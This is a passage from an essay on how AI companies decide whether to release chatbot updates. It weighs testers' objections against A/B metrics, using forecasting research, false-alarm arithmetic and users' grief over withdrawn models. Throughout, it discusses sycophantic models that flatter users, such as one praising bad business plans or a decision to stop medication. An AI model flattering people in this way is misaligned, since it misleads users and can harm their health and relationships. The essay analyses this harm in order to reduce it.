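| Effect of nudges on gym visits | 2.5 more a week | One more every six weeks |
| Effect of text messages on flu vaccination | 4.5 more people per 100 | 2.1 more |
| Effect of 126 nudges by government teams and others | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| Share of psychology findings that would replicate | 54% | 32% |

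In the first three rows, someone who predicted no effect would have been more accurate than the scientists. Product teams in industry also misjudge what will work. Dmitriev (2016) reports that teams at Microsoft believed in each idea enough to build it, but only about a third of the ideas tested improved the metric they were supposed to improve, while a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, people who called themselves experts were especially slow to change their forecasts after receiving new information about the trial.

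Averaging many forecasts sometimes greatly improves accuracy. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academics forecast the effects of 15 treatments. Their average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the actual effects and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. The forecasters' errors were partly independent, so averaging canceled some of them out.

Errors that people share don't cancel. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B tests predicted the results of 50 of them and were right 48.5% of the time. Their confident predictions were no better, and a majority vote was right on only 24 of the 50. They agreed with one another strongly, with a correlation of 0.54 between their answers. The usual formula converts that into a number of independent opinions:

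15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

Other evidence is more favorable to human judgment. *Beyond Opinions About Opinions*, published by GoodUI, a company that sells web design advice, analyzed 70,149 guesses about A/B tests and found that 59% were right. But the share of right guesses ranged from about 13% to 94% on individual tests, so on some tests a large majority made the same mistake. When several testers who work together all dislike a candidate model, their agreement may be little more informative than one tester's opinion.

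### When the metric measures the wrong thing

In these studies, people and formulas tried to predict the same outcome, which researchers later measured, such as how long a worker stayed or which web page did better. A chatbot's A/B test measures ratings and return visits, but a tester who objects to a model is usually worried about what it will do to users. Professionals can't guess the results of A/B tests, which is a good reason to run the tests but is not evidence about whether the results track wellbeing.

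Scoring testers against the A/B test would even reward the wrong people. HH did well on preference and daily return, so this scoring would have credited testers who predicted that users would like it and penalized those who called it bad for users.

Hoffman and colleagues recognized the same difficulty in their study. Length of stay is only a proxy for how good a worker is, and managers might have accepted shorter stays to get faster workers. So they checked output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. That check makes their case against the managers much stronger. A company would have to measure wellbeing to make the same case against testers.

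Lambert quotes a rule of thumb from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos says this is because companies usually collect their data correctly but measure the wrong thing. His claim is hard to reconcile, as a general rule, with 136 comparisons that mostly favored formulas. It makes more sense as advice to check what the data measure whenever they disagree with the anecdotes.

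This evidence doesn't show that testers are good judges of wellbeing, because no study in this literature has tested whether people who read a chatbot's replies can predict its effects on users' lives. Bowen's results suggest that they would exaggerate those effects, as the behavioral scientists did with nudges. A tester who finds a model cloying may imagine users losing friends, but in the largest trial, using a warm model for a month made no detectable difference to emotional health. Lambert also observes that many people at leading AI companies use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, so testers there may not see what an average user sees.

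### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the movies tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula may be excellent, but broken legs are so rare that nobody included them in it.

A broken leg is easy to check, and everyone understands how it affects the outcome. Some objections to a model update are like this. If a tester shows that a candidate praises nine out of ten terrible business plans, or an engineer points out that the company has just trained the model on the same ratings it is using to judge the model, the team has a definite fact that the A/B test does not account for. The remark that HH "felt" slightly off, as OpenAI reported it, is closer to a hunch about the man's mood.

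People see exceptions like the broken leg too often. The hiring managers presumably had a reason for each exception they made, such as an impressive interview, and so did most of the judges. A tester who objects to a candidate model should therefore have to explain why the objection is more than an impression, and why the metrics would not already reflect the problem. An objection that the model flatters people adds a lot, because users may rate a flattering model well, while an objection that its answers are confusing adds little, because users will rate it badly anyway.

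Sales forecasting offers some evidence that people with the right knowledge can improve on a formula. Companies often let managers adjust a statistical forecast of demand. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research on these adjustments, including one study in which managers' forecasts explained an average of 25% of the variation that the statistical model had missed. Knowledge of the particular product made forecasts more accurate, but general knowledge of the industry did not. At a British drug company, large downward adjustments improved the forecasts, while upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them worse on average.

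Downward adjustments probably helped because managers who make large ones usually know of a specific problem, whereas small upward adjustments tend to reflect optimism. On a release team, testers who object to a popular update are adjusting downward, and managers who release a model despite a worse safety score are adjusting upward. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that managers should have to give at least as much justification as testers do.

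### How many false alarms are worth it

Even good testers will raise many false alarms if harmful updates are rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 candidate updates would leave users worse off, and that testers flag 80% of the harmful updates and 15% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful updates | Harmless updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 14.25 | 18.25 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 80.75 | 81.75 |
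| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Only 22% of the flags are right, so a manager looking back over a few years would remember the testers mostly for objecting to good products. But if the company holds every flagged update, it prevents four harmful releases and makes about 14 needless holds. This is worthwhile if a harmful release hurts users more than 14.25 / 4 ≈ 3.6 times as much as a needless hold.

The break-even ratio depends heavily on the assumptions.

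| Harmful updates per 100 | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 15% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 100% | 15% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 80% | 5% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 18.6 |
| 5 | 15% | 15% | 19 |

Reducing false alarms from 15% to 5% helps much more than catching every harmful update, because far more updates are harmless than harmful. In the last row, the testers are guessing, so holding the updates they flag is worthwhile only if a harmful release is 19 times as bad as a needless hold. At that ratio, the company would do just as well to release nothing.

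Counting weeks gives an estimate of the real ratio, assuming that a bad update harms users each week about as much as a good one would have helped them. If holding an update makes users wait four weeks for the next candidate, holding every flagged update is worthwhile only if a harmful one would stay in service for more than about 14 weeks. HH lasted four days, but a fault that users enjoy could easily last 14 weeks. This method understates both irreversible harm, such as a relapse caused by stopping medication, and the value of an update that prevents many serious mistakes.

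Being able to roll back quickly strengthens the case for releasing an update, but only to the extent that the company notices problems. Suppose a harmful release does ten times as much harm as a needless hold if it goes unnoticed, but only twice as much if the company notices and restores the old model. If the company noticed every time, holding flagged updates would not be worthwhile, because two is below the break-even ratio of 3.6. If it noticed half the time, the average would be six, and holding would be worthwhile. With these figures, the company would have to catch about 80% of harmful releases before it could safely rely on rollback.

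A short extra test is often better than either choice. The company could test each flagged update for two more weeks, with clinicians comparing its replies with the old model's and a few thousand users answering specific questions about its advice. Suppose the test identifies three of the four harmful updates and clears 80% of the harmless ones, and that the delay does a tenth as much harm as a needless hold. The next table shows the net benefit of each policy compared with releasing everything, counting the harm from one needless hold as one unit.

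| Cost of a harmful release | Hold every flagged update | Test flagged updates first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.3 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −6.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 65.8 | 56.0 |

Testing is the best policy when deploying a harmful update is between about 1.3 and 10 times as bad as needlessly holding back a good one. Above 10, the one harmful update that the test misses outweighs the needless holds that testing avoids. The test must also be able to detect the harm that worries the testers. A two-week test can show that a model flatters people, but it is too short to show whether the model weakens their skills.

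### What users lose when a company changes or withdraws a model

Users don't miss an update they never received, so the best evidence about the downsides of caution comes from products that became less agreeable or disappeared. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users who found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o felt they had lost a friend. Turley declared a "Code Orange" in the October message that linked to the 5% growth goal, and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen".

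That pressure harms OpenAI first, but it can harm users too. A company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose users to a rival with a more flattering one, and those users will be no better off. OpenAI's experience also shows that a company may not stick to an unpopular decision. By mid-October Altman had announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company later offered a choice of personalities.

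OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but relented within days and kept it for paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then, according to OpenAI, 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant its 800 million weekly users, the figure would be 800,000.

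Some of them tried to build a substitute from the version developers could still access. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who are isolated or neurodivergent may benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that the most attached users could grieve as they would for a friend. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes supporters still campaigning eight months later. In October, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model so that people could run it themselves.

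*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a more systematic study of such losses by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. They analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
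| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had turned into someone else. The team classified the language of posts but did not assess anyone's health, and people who post on these forums are more devoted than most users. The figures therefore show that a sudden change can cause distress, but not how many users felt it, how long it lasted, or whether those users would have been better off keeping the old version.

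Protest alone is poor evidence that withdrawing a model was a mistake. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users were mourning that model in November and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. People seem to get attached to whatever they are used to, including models that OpenAI never criticized as flattering.

Grief of this kind does strengthen the case for acting before release. If OpenAI had held back HH, nobody would have missed it. GPT-4o had been available for well over a year, and withdrawing it hurt people who had built routines around it. A rollback does little harm to users in the first few days and more as they grow attached to the model, but the company may not discover a harm that users enjoy until they are already attached. A company that has to withdraw a model late can reduce the distress by giving notice and letting existing users keep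 it for a while, though OpenAI announced GPT-5 in advance and many people were still upset.

### Whether a company should overrule its users

People at OpenAI were debating paternalism before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika was using OpenAI's language model, and some Replika users had fallen in love with their companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, and some of her colleagues thought this was too risky. Others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

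The argument for leaving adults alone is serious. Users know their own lives better than a tester who sees only the chatbot's replies. A housebound person may have good reasons to want a chatbot that a healthy employee in San Francisco finds clingy. Pleasure is also part of a good life, even when it brings no lasting benefit. And if a company overrules its customers for their own good but misjudges what is good for them, nobody holds it accountable.

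But a company can't avoid choosing for its users, because it has to make some model the default. A team that releases whatever scores best in an A/B test is also choosing for them. Holding back an update leaves people with the product they already have, which interferes with them much less than taking something away. Flattery also differs from most pleasures because it works by misleading people. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant usually wants it to be brilliant, and would be angry to learn that the chatbot praises every plan. A thumbs-up from someone who doesn't know that is weak evidence of what they want.

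Some of the harm also falls on people who never chose to use the chatbot, such as the other person in a quarrel when it tells a user that an apology is unnecessary. Respect for users' choices therefore does not settle how much of this harm a company should allow.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer users at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them when it matters. When the model disagrees, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. The ordinary default would stay, since immediate preference is a reasonable guide for tasks such as coding and summarizing.

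This answers much of the objection, because someone who asks for a coach has consented to unwelcome advice. It also makes release decisions easier, because a company can offer a warmer manner to people who want it without imposing it on everyone. ChatGPT users, for example, can already choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the model's warmth.

Letting users choose a mode works less well for the people most at risk. When Ibrahim and colleagues let participants try three models and keep one, more than half kept the sycophantic one. Someone developing a delusion is unlikely to switch on a mode that questions it. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels steer people even when every mode is optional, and suggest auditing those defaults and labels. A company would also need some limits that apply in every mode, such as never praising a decision to stop taking medication. It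 would have to avoid treating each mode's popularity as another preference metric, or the default would gradually become whichever mode flatters best.

### Rules for overriding a metric

A company can give testers real power without stopping a release for every hunch. Several rules would help, and most would require few resources.

**Written reasons.** A tester who wants to hold an update should describe the behavior, attach replies that show it, name the users it could harm and explain why the A/B test would miss it. Colleagues can then check whether the problem is a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the metric leaves out. Managers who release an update despite a warning should also have to write down their reasons. OpenAI's testers did not record sycophancy as a finding, so it is unclear whether managers overruled a diagnosis or a vague feeling.

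The team should decide what would block a release before it sees the A/B results, because once a candidate has proved popular, everyone has a motive to judge its faults minor. It could set a maximum acceptable decline on each safety test and have two independent objections automatically trigger the two-week test. It should also limit how long a hold can last, so that an objection lapses if further testing doesn't support it.

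The research on formulas suggests going further. Grove and Meehl count interviewers' ratings among the facts that a formula can use, and the advantage they found lies in how a formula combines facts. Testers could score every candidate for flattery from 1 to 5, and a rule could give that score a fixed weight. Their perception would then count without anyone having to win an argument in a release meeting. No such rule can cover every fault, so testers would still need a way to report new ones.

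Testers should compare the old and new models blind, because those who know which model is new may look for faults in it, or hesitate to criticize a project that colleagues have worked on for months. They should read pairs of replies in random order, without labels or A/B results, and write down their verdicts before discussing them. If a tester picks the new model as more flattering in 16 of 20 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, since guessing would produce at least 16 only about 0.6% of the time. Including some pairs in which both replies come from the old model would show how often testers see differences that aren't there. Colleagues tend to share blind spots, so the group should include people from outside the company, such as clinicians and ordinary users.

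A company can't identify its best testers by seniority, just as Angelova and colleagues could not have identified the best judges that way. It has to record each tester's verdicts and compare them with what happened, which takes time. If a tester has flagged ten updates and four proved harmful, the tester's true rate of correct flags could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The company could learn faster by slipping in models deliberately made more flattering and counting how many each tester catches.

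The record will also be incomplete if a flagged update never reaches any users, because the company can count the harmful updates that testers missed but not the good ones they stopped. Courts have the same problem. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. A company can use a simpler method. Unless the objection concerns an immediate danger, it can offer some of the updates it holds back to a small group of informed volunteers, randomly assign half of the group to the old version, and survey both halves about their wellbeing.
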